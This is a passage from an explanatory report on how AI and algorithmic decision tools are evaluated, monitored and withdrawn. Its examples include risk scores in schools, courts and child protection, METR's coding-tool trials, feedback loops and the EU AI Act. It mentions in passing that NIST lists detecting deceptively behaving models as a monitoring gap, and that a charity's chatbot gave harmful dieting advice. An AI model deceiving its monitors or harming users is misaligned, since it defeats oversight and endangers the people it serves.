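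The design also measures only the effect of the label. If counsellors ignored the labels and gave a little more help for each step down in the score, graduation might improve without any jump at the cut-off. Perdomo and colleagues ran a second test that could detect some of these wider effects, and it was inconclusive too.

If DEWS did achieve little, one likely reason is that a warning alone doesn't help a pupil. The education department recommended that schools start with high-risk pupils and offered training, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that the department did not prescribe how to act on a score. No one systematically recorded what schools did, so evaluators can't tell whether pupils labeled high-risk got no extra help or got help that didn't work.

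Schools may also have learned little new from the scores. Perdomo and colleagues built a second model that used only facts about a pupil's school and district, and compared the 11% of pupils each model ranked most at risk. In the individual model's group, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the school-level model's group. The researchers argue that raising a pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points would do equal good in either group, so Wisconsin could have directed help just as well without individual scores.

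That argument depends on how the help works. If tutoring instead helps a fixed share of the pupils who would otherwise fail to graduate on time, the individual model is better, because 39% of the pupils it picks are in that group, compared with 32% for the school-level model. Tutoring would then help about 22% more pupils graduate on time. The school-level model also tends to miss struggling pupils at good schools, but it is much cheaper and needs no personal data, so the state could reasonably have tried it first.

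Randomised trials of similar warning systems have also found little effect. Perdomo and colleagues describe one in which about half of 73 schools adopted a system. After a year, slightly fewer pupils in those schools were chronically absent, but the system had no effect on suspensions or low grades. The schools had found it hard to put into practice. A second trial, which followed 41 schools for two years, had similar results.

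### When the outcome depends on the decision

Wisconsin could eventually see which pupils graduated, whatever their label, but courts can't observe all the outcomes they would need to test a risk score. A judge who releases someone before trial can find out whether that person commits a crime or misses a court date. If the judge requires cash bail instead, nobody learns how the person would have behaved without it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Testing a score only on released people doesn't solve it, because judges choose whom to release partly based on information that isn't in the data.

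*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to compare the decisions of a judge alone, a judge with a risk score, and the score alone. It counts as mistakes both releasing someone who then breaks the rules and requiring cash bail from someone who would have followed them without it, though courts can observe only the first.

Suppose that chance decides whether a judge sees the score, with 1,000 invented cases in each group:

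| | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new arrest | 560 | 582 |
| Released, new arrest | 140 | 138 |
| Cash bail, would not have been arrested if released | unknown | unknown |
| Cash bail, would have been arrested if released | unknown | unknown |

Because chance formed the groups, about the same number of people in each would have stayed out of trouble if released. The judge with the score safely released 22 more of them, so 22 fewer must have faced bail needlessly:

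change in needless bail = safe releases by judge alone − safe releases by judge with score = 560 − 582 = −22

There were also two fewer releases that ended in an arrest, so the score prevented 24 mistakes per 1,000 cases. We can calculate this without knowing how many needless bail decisions there were in either group. The method assumes the score affects people's behaviour only through the judge's decision, so it would fail if a judge told defendants about their scores and some became more careful as a result.

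The score's performance without a judge is harder to assess because no court based its decisions on the score alone. Suppose the score disagrees with the judge in 300 of the first 1,000 cases. In 200 of those, it recommends bail for someone the judge released, and 50 of these people were later arrested. Following the score in these 200 cases would have avoided 50 mistakes but added 150 by requiring bail from people who were not arrested, a net increase of 100.

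The score also recommends release for 100 people from whom the judge required bail, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if released without it. If all of them would have stayed out of trouble, the score corrects 100 of the judge's mistakes, and if none would have, it adds 100. Overall, the score alone makes between 0 and 200 more mistakes than the judge. This range is wide, but it rules out the score making fewer mistakes than the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow such ranges by using the outcomes in both randomised groups.

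### The Dane County trial

They applied the method to a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The Public Safety Assessment uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond, which is release without a deposit. Chance decided whether the judge received the assessment. These are interim results from 1,891 first-arrest cases, with percentages calculated from the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published:

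| | Judge did not see the assessment | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment recommended cash bail | 36% | 35% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25% | 26% |
| Judge's decision differed from the recommendation | 30% | 24% |
| Differed when it recommended cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Differed when it recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |

The judge agreed with the recommendation in 70% of cases without seeing it, and seeing it increased agreement by 5.6 percentage points. The agreement rate alone would therefore greatly overstate the assessment's influence. Seeing the recommendation moved some decisions towards cash bail and others towards release, so the overall use of cash bail hardly changed.

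The judge's decisions did not become significantly more accurate for any of the three outcomes, and the estimates were fairly precise. Separate analyses of white, non-white, male and female defendants also showed no significant improvement.

The assessment alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have required bail from more people who didn't need it. Without seeing the assessment, the judge released 195 people for whom it recommended bail, and required bail from 89 for whom it recommended release. Even if none of the 89 would have broken the rules after release, the assessment would have made more mistakes than the judge unless at least 27% of the 195 did. Across the whole trial, only 5% of people were arrested for a new violent crime, so the judge almost certainly made fewer mistakes on that outcome. The comparisons are closer for missing court (18%) and any new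 crime (25%).

However, this way of counting treats requiring bail needlessly as equal to a violent crime. By that standard, releasing everybody would probably score better than both the judge and the assessment. Someone who thinks a violent crime is ten times as bad could reach a different conclusion, and readers can apply the method with their own weights. Requiring bail also doesn't always keep someone in jail, since some people pay it.

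Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that a large language model would have made worse decisions than the judge. Their paper dates from October 2024, so this is weak evidence about today's models. Researchers can use the same method to test a new model on the same cases without letting it decide anything, although the training data of a model trained since the data became public might include the outcomes.

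### Kentucky's judges

In the months after Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory statewide, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to a study by the law professor Megan Stevenson that The Intercept (2020) reported. The rise was larger for people with low or moderate scores. By early 2016 more than half of the initial rise had disappeared, and Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

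The change over time in Kentucky is weaker evidence than Dane County's trial, because other things may have affected bail decisions in those years. But the Kentucky study shows that judges may follow a score when it is new and gradually stop, which a trial of individual cases could miss. Overriding the assessment seems to have undone much of what Kentucky's reform achieved, whereas in Dane County it avoided some needless bail. We can't conclude from the override rate alone that Kentucky's judges were wrong, because that depends on how the people they stopped releasing would have behaved if released.

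Stevenson and Doleac (2018) studied reforms in Kentucky and Virginia and concluded that the effects of risk scores depend crucially on how judges use them. *Judging Risk* found that Virginia judges varied widely in their use of risk assessment in sentencing and disagreed about whether it belonged there. Grimon and Mills report in a later paper on child protection that the Dane County trial evaluated only one judge, so differences among judges limit what anyone can infer from it.

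Judges may also use a score to defend a decision they would have made anyway. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, found that they selectively invoked scores to justify punitive conditions before trial. If judges cite a high score when they want to be strict and ignore a low one, court records will make the score look more influential than it is. Interviews can't reveal how often this happens, but randomising which judges see a score would show how much it changes their decisions.

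### A child protection trial with better results

Child protection workers have to decide quickly which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and they can't visit every family. Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) ran a pre-registered randomised trial in a Colorado county with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. For a random set of families, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the agency would remove a child from home within two years. Using the score was optional, but teams consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

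Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in cases where the score was available than in the control group. A broader index of harm, based on hospital records, also improved slightly. Hospital records were a good choice of outcome because the agency does not control them. The score could have affected a count of confirmed abuse cases by changing which families the agency investigated.

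Workers achieved this by investigating more of the children who were being harmed and fewer of those in better health. They still investigated about 30% of reports overall, and did not investigate more of the families with high scores. Notes from the team discussions suggest that the score drew workers' attention to facts it did not include, such as a recent change in a family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, leaving more time to consider the new allegation. The gains were concentrated in complex cases, which fits this explanation.

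Workers also had reason not to follow the score mechanically. A family at high risk of losing a child to foster care may gain little from another investigation, while a family with a lower score may have a new problem that a visit could help solve. The same issue arose in section 1's clinic, where the useful calls were those that would change what a patient did.

Nobody randomised families to decisions by the score alone, which would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills instead used the trial data to estimate the likely results of such decisions, and concluded that workers with the score would probably do better than the score alone. That conclusion relies on more assumptions than the main finding does.

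The true effect may be smaller than the estimated 21%, which applies to all the children in the group, including those for whom the score made no difference to the decision. Suppose the score led to an additional investigation for one child in ten, while other children lost one, so that the total stayed the same. For injuries to fall by 21%, that tenth would otherwise have had to suffer at least 21% of all the injuries, and the investigations would have had to prevent nearly all of them. The score might also have improved the investigations themselves, for instance through better notes from the morning meeting.

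The researchers were not fully independent of the tool, because the study belongs to a wider research programme co-led by Rhema Vaithianathan, who developed the score with colleagues. Pre-registration and outside hospital data reduce the risk of bias, but an independent replication would help. Grimon and Mills also describe a trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues of a similar tool. That trial found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but it was disrupted by the pandemic and was too small to detect effects on children's health.

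### Why child protection may be different

If a score works only by changing decisions, its effect on outcomes is:

effect = share of decisions the score changes × average benefit of each change

A score achieves nothing if either factor is zero. This makes it easier to test the possible explanations for the Colorado result.

Override rates alone don't explain these results. Colorado's workers were as free to ignore the score as Dane County's judge was, and high scores did not lead them to investigate more of those families. The judge's decisions moved towards the assessment, but the changes brought no measurable benefit. Forcing officials to obey a score increases the first factor but can reduce the second, particularly when officials know something important that the score leaves out. In Kentucky, judges returned to their old habits, which reduced the first factor.

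The action attached to the score explains more. A Colorado team had to decide that morning whether to investigate, and an investigation can protect a child. Chicago's commanders had a list of names and no clear plan, and Wisconsin's schools had to find their own ways to help. Saunders and colleagues found that listed people in Chicago had more contact with police, so the list did change what officers did. But there was little reason to expect a brief conversation with an officer to prevent a shooting. This explanation fits Dane County less well, because the judge there also had a clear decision to make. The assessment may have added too little to what the judge already knew.

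Colorado's workers also made decisions in teams. Grimon and Mills found that the score improved equity more in larger teams, perhaps because colleagues question each other's assumptions. But workers were not randomly assigned to teams, so the larger teams may have differed in other ways.

A score can also affect some groups differently from others. In Wisconsin, White pupils with an 80% chance of graduating scored about 0.35, while non-White pupils with the same chance scored about 0.6. Since a lower score meant higher priority, a school that started with the lowest scores would have helped the White pupils first. Some US states have held off using child protection scores for fear of bias. In a Colorado trial, workers with access to the score investigated fewer of the Black children it rated low-risk, with no detectable increase in harm. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income roughly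 halved, but these changes were not statistically significant. Black children made up only 4% of the sample, or fewer than 200, which is too few to establish whether the score was safe for them.

These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the studies also differ in their outcomes, designs and statistical power. A better test would randomise the score and the action separately. For example, a school district could randomly assign its schools to get risk scores, extra tutors, both or neither. If tutors helped just as much without scores, the district could stop paying for the software. If they helped more with scores, it would know that the scores were directing help to the right pupils.

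## How long does a result hold after rollout?

A trial's result applies to one version of a system, used by particular people in particular months. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, a paper on medical risk scores, notes that every prediction model has an expiry date, though usually nobody states it. Several kinds of change can make a finding about an AI intervention out of date:

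- The supplier updates the model, so staff are no longer using what the evaluators tested.
- Users adapt. They may get better with a tool or start to ignore it, as Kentucky's judges seem to have done with their risk assessments.
- The population shifts. When COVID-19 first hit New York City, survival rates, treatments and the mix of patients all kept changing, and models that predicted patients' survival became less reliable, according to *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*.
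- The comparison changes. If officers start using a free chatbot to write reports, a specialised tool has less to add.

Drift is a change in a system's performance caused by changes in its inputs, users or surroundings. Even when there is no drift, a tool's effect can shrink if people get better at doing the job without it.

In *Knowledge Decays*, Munger (2019) argued that social scientists can make large errors by relying on old findings about things that change quickly, such as the internet. A reply, *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, suggested that he was too pessimistic and emphasised the value of understanding the mechanisms behind a finding. Both points seem right for AI tools. A measurement of the time saved by last year's software is probably out of date, but the reason the saving was small may still apply.

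### METR's trials with software developers

Findings about AI coding tools have gone out of date especially fast. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, ran a randomised trial of these tools (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers to complete 246 real tasks in large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years.

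Each developer listed tasks and forecast how long they would take with and without AI. The equivalent of a coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used a code editor called Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Fixing the tasks in advance avoided a weakness of earlier studies, which had counted lines of code or pieces of work submitted. AI can raise those counts by writing wordier code or splitting one job into several. METR measured:

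change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The developers forecast that tasks would take 24% less time with AI, while experts in economics and machine learning predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, the developers still thought AI had saved them 20% of their time.

Becker and colleagues warned that future models might well speed up developers in the same setting. In August 2025 METR started a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex that can carry out much of a task on their own. It covered more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these estimates:

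| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the second trial doesn't establish that AI saved time. But something probably changed between the trials. If these are the usual 95% intervals and the estimates are independent, a gap as large as that between +19% and −18% would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. This calculation doesn't account for any differences between the ten developers who returned and the six who didn't.

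METR considers its new estimates unreliable, mainly because developers had become more reluctant to work without AI. More of them refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged some from joining. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to end up doing them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

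An invented example shows how much this could matter. A developer has 100 tasks that each take the same time without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 70% on the other 40, so the average saving is:

(60 × 10% + 40 × 70%) / 100 = 34%

If the developer submits only the first 60 tasks, the trial will find a saving of about 10%. That estimate is valid for those tasks, but they are the ones where AI helps least. Randomisation can't correct for this selection, because the developer chose the tasks before the coin flip.

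Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people gave up on the hardest ones, working without AI would look faster than it was. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, which made their recorded times less reliable.

METR thinks that its estimates probably understate the benefit of AI, and that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. A redesigned trial could be shorter with higher pay, or could randomise whole developers, so that each uses AI for everything or for nothing. Randomising developers would stop them from picking tasks, but it would have less statistical power and might put off even more of those who are enthusiastic about AI.

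### Surveys as a substitute

As trials become harder to run, evaluators may turn to surveys, where reported speedups can exceed the gain in the value of the work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked. One likely reason is that people use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before. A researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week, and learn little from it.

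Epoch AI had the same problem when it used language models to estimate how long engineers would have taken to produce their output without AI. Its figures are an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

Even the lower figures in the survey are open to doubt. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. Seven respondents claimed a tenfold gain or more in at least two answers. METR could check the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

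Other research on coding tools has the same pattern. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review, found that positive effects were more common in perceptions than in objective measurements. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of these tools, reports that field experiments have had conflicting results on whether developers complete more work with AI. Most earlier field studies tested a fixed model for a fairly short time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed the same developers for 28 months, from before most of them used AI until it wrote most of their code. A study that long can reveal changes that a short trial would miss, but a lot else can change at the company in that time and affect the results.

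Null and negative results go out of date just as positive ones do. A company that banned coding assistants in 2026 because of METR's first trial would have been relying on evidence about models its staff no longer used. A police force would make the same mistake if it rejected today's report-writing software only because Draft One saved no measurable time in Manchester. But an old null result doesn't show that the new version works, so the sensible response is to run another trial.

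### When success looks like failure

Even if the software stays the same, its records can mislead. When staff respond to a correct forecast and prevent the bad outcome, the forecast looks wrong, as in section 1's clinic. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in this position as a "victim of its own success". Suppose a score correctly rates 100 people as having a 30% risk of a bad outcome under usual care. Staff give all of them extra help, which halves the risk, and only 15 have bad outcomes. An analyst who checks the score's calibration, meaning whether predicted risks match what happens, will find that it predicted twice as many bad outcomes as occurred.

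Retraining the model on the new data could then cause harm. Suppose staff help everyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more. The retrained model predicts a 15% risk for people like these, so staff stop helping them, and 30 in every 100 have bad outcomes again.

A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. In a hypothetical example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model gives certain patients with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The patients die without it, which makes the model look right, and after retraining, the model puts their chance of survival at 0%. Even if ECMO improved enough to save such patients, the hospital's data would never show it.

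*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* found that a model can stay accurate after rollout while harming patients, and that getting worse at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones may be a sign that a model is helping patients.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated this problem in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023), using a score that predicts which patients will have to return to hospital within 30 days. Several of the researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. The team assumed that doctors would book follow-up appointments for high-risk patients, then made the score less accurate and measured how long different monitoring methods took to detect the drop. A method that ignored the appointments was the fastest when the score got worse for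 all patients, partly because the score's apparent accuracy had already dropped when doctors started using it. In other cases, the method was among the slowest.

### Keeping a comparison group

The most direct remedy is a holdout group, a small random group of people whose care continues without the tool. In the example above, the 15 bad outcomes could mean several things, and a holdout group can tell them apart:

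| What is going on | Bad outcomes per 100 people helped | Bad outcomes per 100 people held out |
|---|---|---|
| The score is right and the help halves the risk | 15 | 30 |
| The true risk has fallen to 20% and the help cuts it by a quarter | 15 | 20 |
| The true risk has fallen to 15% and the help does nothing | 15 | 15 |

The holdout group also provides retraining data that the help has not distorted. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) shows how to choose the group's size. A group that is too small makes the updated score poor, while one that is too large leaves too many people without a useful score. The paper proves that, with a well-chosen size, the total harm from these two problems can grow no faster than N^(2/3) for a population of N people. At that rate, a population eight times as large would have about four times the total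 harm, or half as much per person. Holdout groups are therefore easier to justify in a national programme than in a single clinic.

Withholding help from a holdout group can still do serious harm. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 30% risk of a bad outcome, and 100 of them are randomly assigned to the holdout group. If the help halves the risk, the comparison has roughly a 90% chance of detecting the effect, but about 15 people in the holdout group will have bad outcomes that the help would have prevented. That may be acceptable when nobody knows whether the help works. After a good trial has shown that it does, a hospital would need a strong reason to keep withholding it, such as signs that the effect had faded.

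Without a holdout group, analysts can try to adjust for who got help. If doctors leave one in ten patients of a certain kind untreated, each untreated patient can stand in for ten. Like matching, this fails if the data leave out something that affected both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes. Feng and colleagues note that it also fails if doctors treat every high-risk patient, which is more likely the more accurate the model is. An earlier paper, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022), used simulations to examine how too much trust in a model may delay the discovery that it has got worse.

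Staggering updates is a cheaper option. A police force could give a new version of its software to a random half of its stations a month early and compare them with the stations still using the old one. The comparison shows whether the update improved or worsened results, but not whether either version is better than having no software. The supplier also has to keep the old version running.

Evaluators also need a log of which version each person used and when. Suppose a tool saves ten minutes per report for six months, and then an update makes each report take four minutes longer than it would without the tool. If officers write the same number of reports in each half of the year, someone who analyses the whole year will find an average saving of three minutes per report and may recommend keeping the tool.

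Organisations can decide in advance what will trigger an update or a new trial. Every 500 patients, the New York researchers checked their COVID-19 models on the latest 2,000 and updated any model whose calibration error had passed a set limit. The updated models always did better than the originals. If staff act on a model's scores, though, its calibration error could pass the limit because their help is preventing the outcomes it predicted. Better triggers for a new trial would be a major update to the model, a big change in how often staff follow it, or a shrinking gap between the holdout group and everyone else.

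### Why repeated checks need correction

A team that monitors a tool will test its data many times, which raises the risk of a false alarm just as testing many outcomes does. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the risk for trials that compare two equally good treatments and check the growing data at regular intervals:

| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm if each look uses the 5% level | Level per look that keeps the total at 5% |
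|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Five independent tests would give at least one false alarm 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). The figure for five looks is only 14% because each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. A team that tests each month's data separately doesn't get this benefit, and its chance of at least one false alarm over a year would be 46% (1 − 0.95¹²).

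Pocock illustrated the correction with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. At the fifth look, tumours had shrunk in 53% of patients on one combination and 34% on the other. The p-value was about 0.04, which would be significant in a single test but is above the corrected limit of 0.0158. He called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, says researchers should choose in advance how to correct for repeated looks at the data and put the method in the trial protocol. It gives the false-alarm rate for five looks as about 19%, but that is Pocock's figure for ten. Pocock's figure for five is 14%, which *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* also gives.

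These corrections are harder to apply to monitoring, which may have no planned end. Repeated testing at the 5% level will eventually produce a false alarm if it continues indefinitely. Feng and colleagues instead allowed a 10% chance of any false alarm over a monitoring period of 4,000 time points. A stricter limit makes real problems slower to detect. A hospital monitoring deaths might reasonably accept more false alarms than one deciding whether a tool saves time, as long as it investigates an alarm before withdrawing a tool.

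### What NIST found about monitoring

Methods for monitoring AI systems after rollout are still immature, according to a March 2026 report from NIST, the US standards agency. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on 87 papers and three workshops with government and outside experts. They sorted monitoring into six categories and listed gaps and obstacles in each, including these:

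| Category | What monitoring asks | What is missing or difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Agreed baselines, ways to detect drift, and correct answers to check against |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Bringing together logs from many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Research on how people and AI systems affect each other over time |
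| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Detecting models that behave deceptively |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? | Tracking of violations of the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Ways to measure benefits to people |

Some of the obstacles apply to every category. There are no trusted standards for monitoring methods, companies have little incentive to publish their failures, and thorough monitoring is expensive. Workshop participants also wanted to know how often to re-evaluate a system, and the report cites earlier work on what should trigger a re-evaluation. Rao and colleagues leave these questions open.

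None of the six categories covers what would have happened without the system, partly because the report focuses on the system and the parts that interact with it directly. Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies, which could include a comparison group.

In *Position*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop want governments to connect data on how people use AI with data on incidents and wider effects. This would make it easier to look for causes, but researchers would still need a good comparison. If the companies that use a system most also have the most accidents, their work may simply be more dangerous.

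### What the EU requires

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in policing, education and welfare, to set up a monitoring system in proportion to the risks. They must actively collect and analyse data on performance throughout the AI system's lifetime. The data must allow them to evaluate whether the AI system still complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* gives the text as amended up to 27 July 2026.

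Each provider needs a written monitoring plan in its technical documentation. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on these plans, including a template. Providers already covered by certain EU product laws can build the new requirements into their existing monitoring if it protects people equally well.

A provider's duty to collect data does not cover "sensitive operational data" held by police and other law enforcement agencies that use the systems. This exemption is reasonable, because a software company shouldn't automatically get details of live investigations. But the exempt records may be the ones that show whether a tool led officers to the right suspect, so a provider could meet its duty while knowing little about what its product does when police use it. Police forces could still study those records themselves or give independent researchers secure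 access.

Even without the exemption, a provider could comply with Article 72 without measuring whether its product improves outcomes. The article requires data on performance and compliance but does not mention a comparison group. It also sets no date when permission to use a system expires.

### Logs are not evaluations

Compliance records can be misleading when people treat them as evidence of impact. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines two US reporting schemes for driverless cars. Companies testing cars in California had to report the miles they drove and their disengagements, when the car leaves self-driving mode. A federal order requires companies to report certain crashes. Both schemes are useful for spotting problems, but neither was designed to show which company's cars are safer, or whether driverless cars are safer than human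 drivers.

Suppose company A reports 40 crashes and company B reports 10. If A's cars drove 20 million miles and B's drove 2 million, A had two crashes per million miles and B had five. The federal crash reports don't include the mileage needed to calculate these rates. Even with the mileage, the comparison could mislead, because A might have driven mostly on quiet suburban roads, or B might have better sensors that record minor bumps A misses. To find out whether either company makes roads safer, an evaluator would also need the crash rate of human drivers on the same kinds of road.

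Lin and colleagues describe a study that came closer. It compared crashes over 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars with benchmarks for human drivers. The comparison depended on mileage data from Waymo, which has an interest in the result. Severe crashes are so rare that showing a difference in their rate could take hundreds of millions of miles.

One proposal is that evaluators write an "evaluation contract" before they interpret their data. It would define the claim, the outcome that would support it, the number of opportunities for that outcome, and the conditions the claim covers. It would also record how the data were produced, who has access to them, and who chose the comparison. The contract would make a missing comparison easier to notice, though it wouldn't guarantee a good one.

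The best time to write the contract is before rollout, because some data can't be recovered later. To estimate the effect of new software, a police force would need to record not just the alerts but also which shifts had access, which version they used, what officers did in response to alerts, and what happened on comparable shifts without the software.

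## Why are systems withdrawn, and how often because they did not work?

Officials withdraw AI systems for many reasons, and an impact evaluation that finds no benefit rarely seems to be the main one. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), from Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab, provides the broadest evidence. It lists 61 cases in which governments or their suppliers cancelled or paused an automated decision system. Worries about effectiveness contributed to about half of those decisions, but they may have come from a careful study or from a manager's impression.

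### Sixty-one cancelled systems

Redden and her co-authors collected their cases in 2020 from Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. They asked researchers and campaign groups for examples and searched news stories and government documents. The cases had an average of 2.4 causes each.

| Factor in the decision | Cases | Share of the 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Government concern about effectiveness | 31 | 51% |
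| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 | 21% |
| Critical government review | 12 | 20% |
| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 | 10% |
| Supplier's decision to stop offering the system | 3 | 5% |
| Other | 5 | 8% |

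Effectiveness here means whether a system did what its designers intended, which it can do without improving people's lives. In a few cases officials did have good evidence. While the German state of Baden-Württemberg was testing PRECOBS, a crime forecasting system, it invited an independent review, which informed its decision not to adopt the system.

The 51% also depends on which cases count. Eighteen of the 61 were bans or moratoriums on technology that the authority had apparently not yet used, many of them on police facial recognition. The other 43 were systems that somebody had at least begun to develop. Among those 43, the share involving worries about effectiveness is between 30% (13 of 43), if all 18 bans also involved such worries, and 72% (31 of 43), if none did.

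Of the 61 systems, 31 were already in use when their owners stopped them. Of those 31, 17 had attracted investigative or critical media coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge. Redden and colleagues found that journalists had often been the first to tell the public that a system existed.

### Different lists, different reasons

Newer research gives a lower figure for poor performance. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 abandoned systems. Ethical concerns such as bias or surveillance contributed to the abandonment of 81 of these systems, and problems with the model's performance contributed in 23.

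They also surveyed people who build or manage AI systems, who described 12 abandoned projects and five more that they thought their organisations should have abandoned. The results were almost the opposite. Respondents cited development problems, such as missing data or a model that wasn't good enough, in 14 of the 17 cases, and ethical concerns in only three.

| Collection | Where the cases came from | Cases | Share in which performance was a factor |
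|---|---|---|---|
| Redden and colleagues | Experts, news and government documents | 61 | 51% |
| Chappidi and Singh, database | Reported incidents and controversies | 91 | 25% |
| Chappidi and Singh, survey | People who work on AI systems | 17 | 82%, counting all development problems |

Most of this disagreement probably arises because the researchers used different sources. People add a system to an incident database because it caused a scandal, so scandal is the main reason that systems in these databases were ended. Staff know about projects that failed before anyone outside had heard of them. The survey had only 28 usable responses, so its 82% is a rough figure, but it suggests that public lists miss many quiet failures. They could easily have missed Anchorage's decision to drop Draft One because it saved so little time.

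The lists also leave out every system that is still running. Suppose public bodies in one country use 1,000 AI systems, of which 400 are useless, and they withdraw 40 useless systems and 40 useful ones. Half of the withdrawals then involve a useless system, which is close to the Cardiff figure, but 360 useless systems are still in use. If they had withdrawn 200 of each kind, the share would still be half, but only 200 useless systems would be left. So we can't tell from the reasons for withdrawals how good governments are at stopping systems that don't work. To find out, somebody would have to evaluate a random sample of the systems in use.

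### How long abandonment takes

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which ended with an organisation abandoning the system in at least one place. The researchers chose varied, well-documented cases, so these figures do not show how often such campaigns succeed. They also defined abandonment as stopping because of actual or potential harm, so a tool dropped only for being useless would not count.

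The campaigns tended to follow the same steps, though not always in the same order. Outsiders discovered the system or the harm, gathered evidence, publicised it and argued with the owner. The owner or a higher authority then decided whether to repair the system, abandon it or leave it alone. Epic's second sepsis model is an example of a repair. If a system was abandoned, its owner still had to deal with what it left behind.

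The time it took to withdraw a system varied widely. A US eating disorder charity shut down its chatbot, Tessa, two days after an activist's screenshots of its dieting advice went viral. Pittsburgh police ran a crime forecasting pilot for 20 months before the public found out, and the city took another 20 months to announce that the pilot had ended. Oregon stopped using a child welfare risk score two weeks after a critical Associated Press story, four years into the pilot.

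Chatbots and other consumer products were withdrawn faster, partly because the people harmed knew they were using them. People may never learn that a government agency has scored them. Lawsuits were the slowest route to withdrawal. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home care budgets, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before reaching a settlement.

Most owners who abandoned a system did so by choice, and few publicly explained why. Johnson and colleagues suspect that some had unstated reasons, such as money or pressure from shareholders. This also weakens any count of reasons, because a city may find it easier to cite privacy than to admit that the system it bought did not work.

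### Gunshot detection in Chicago

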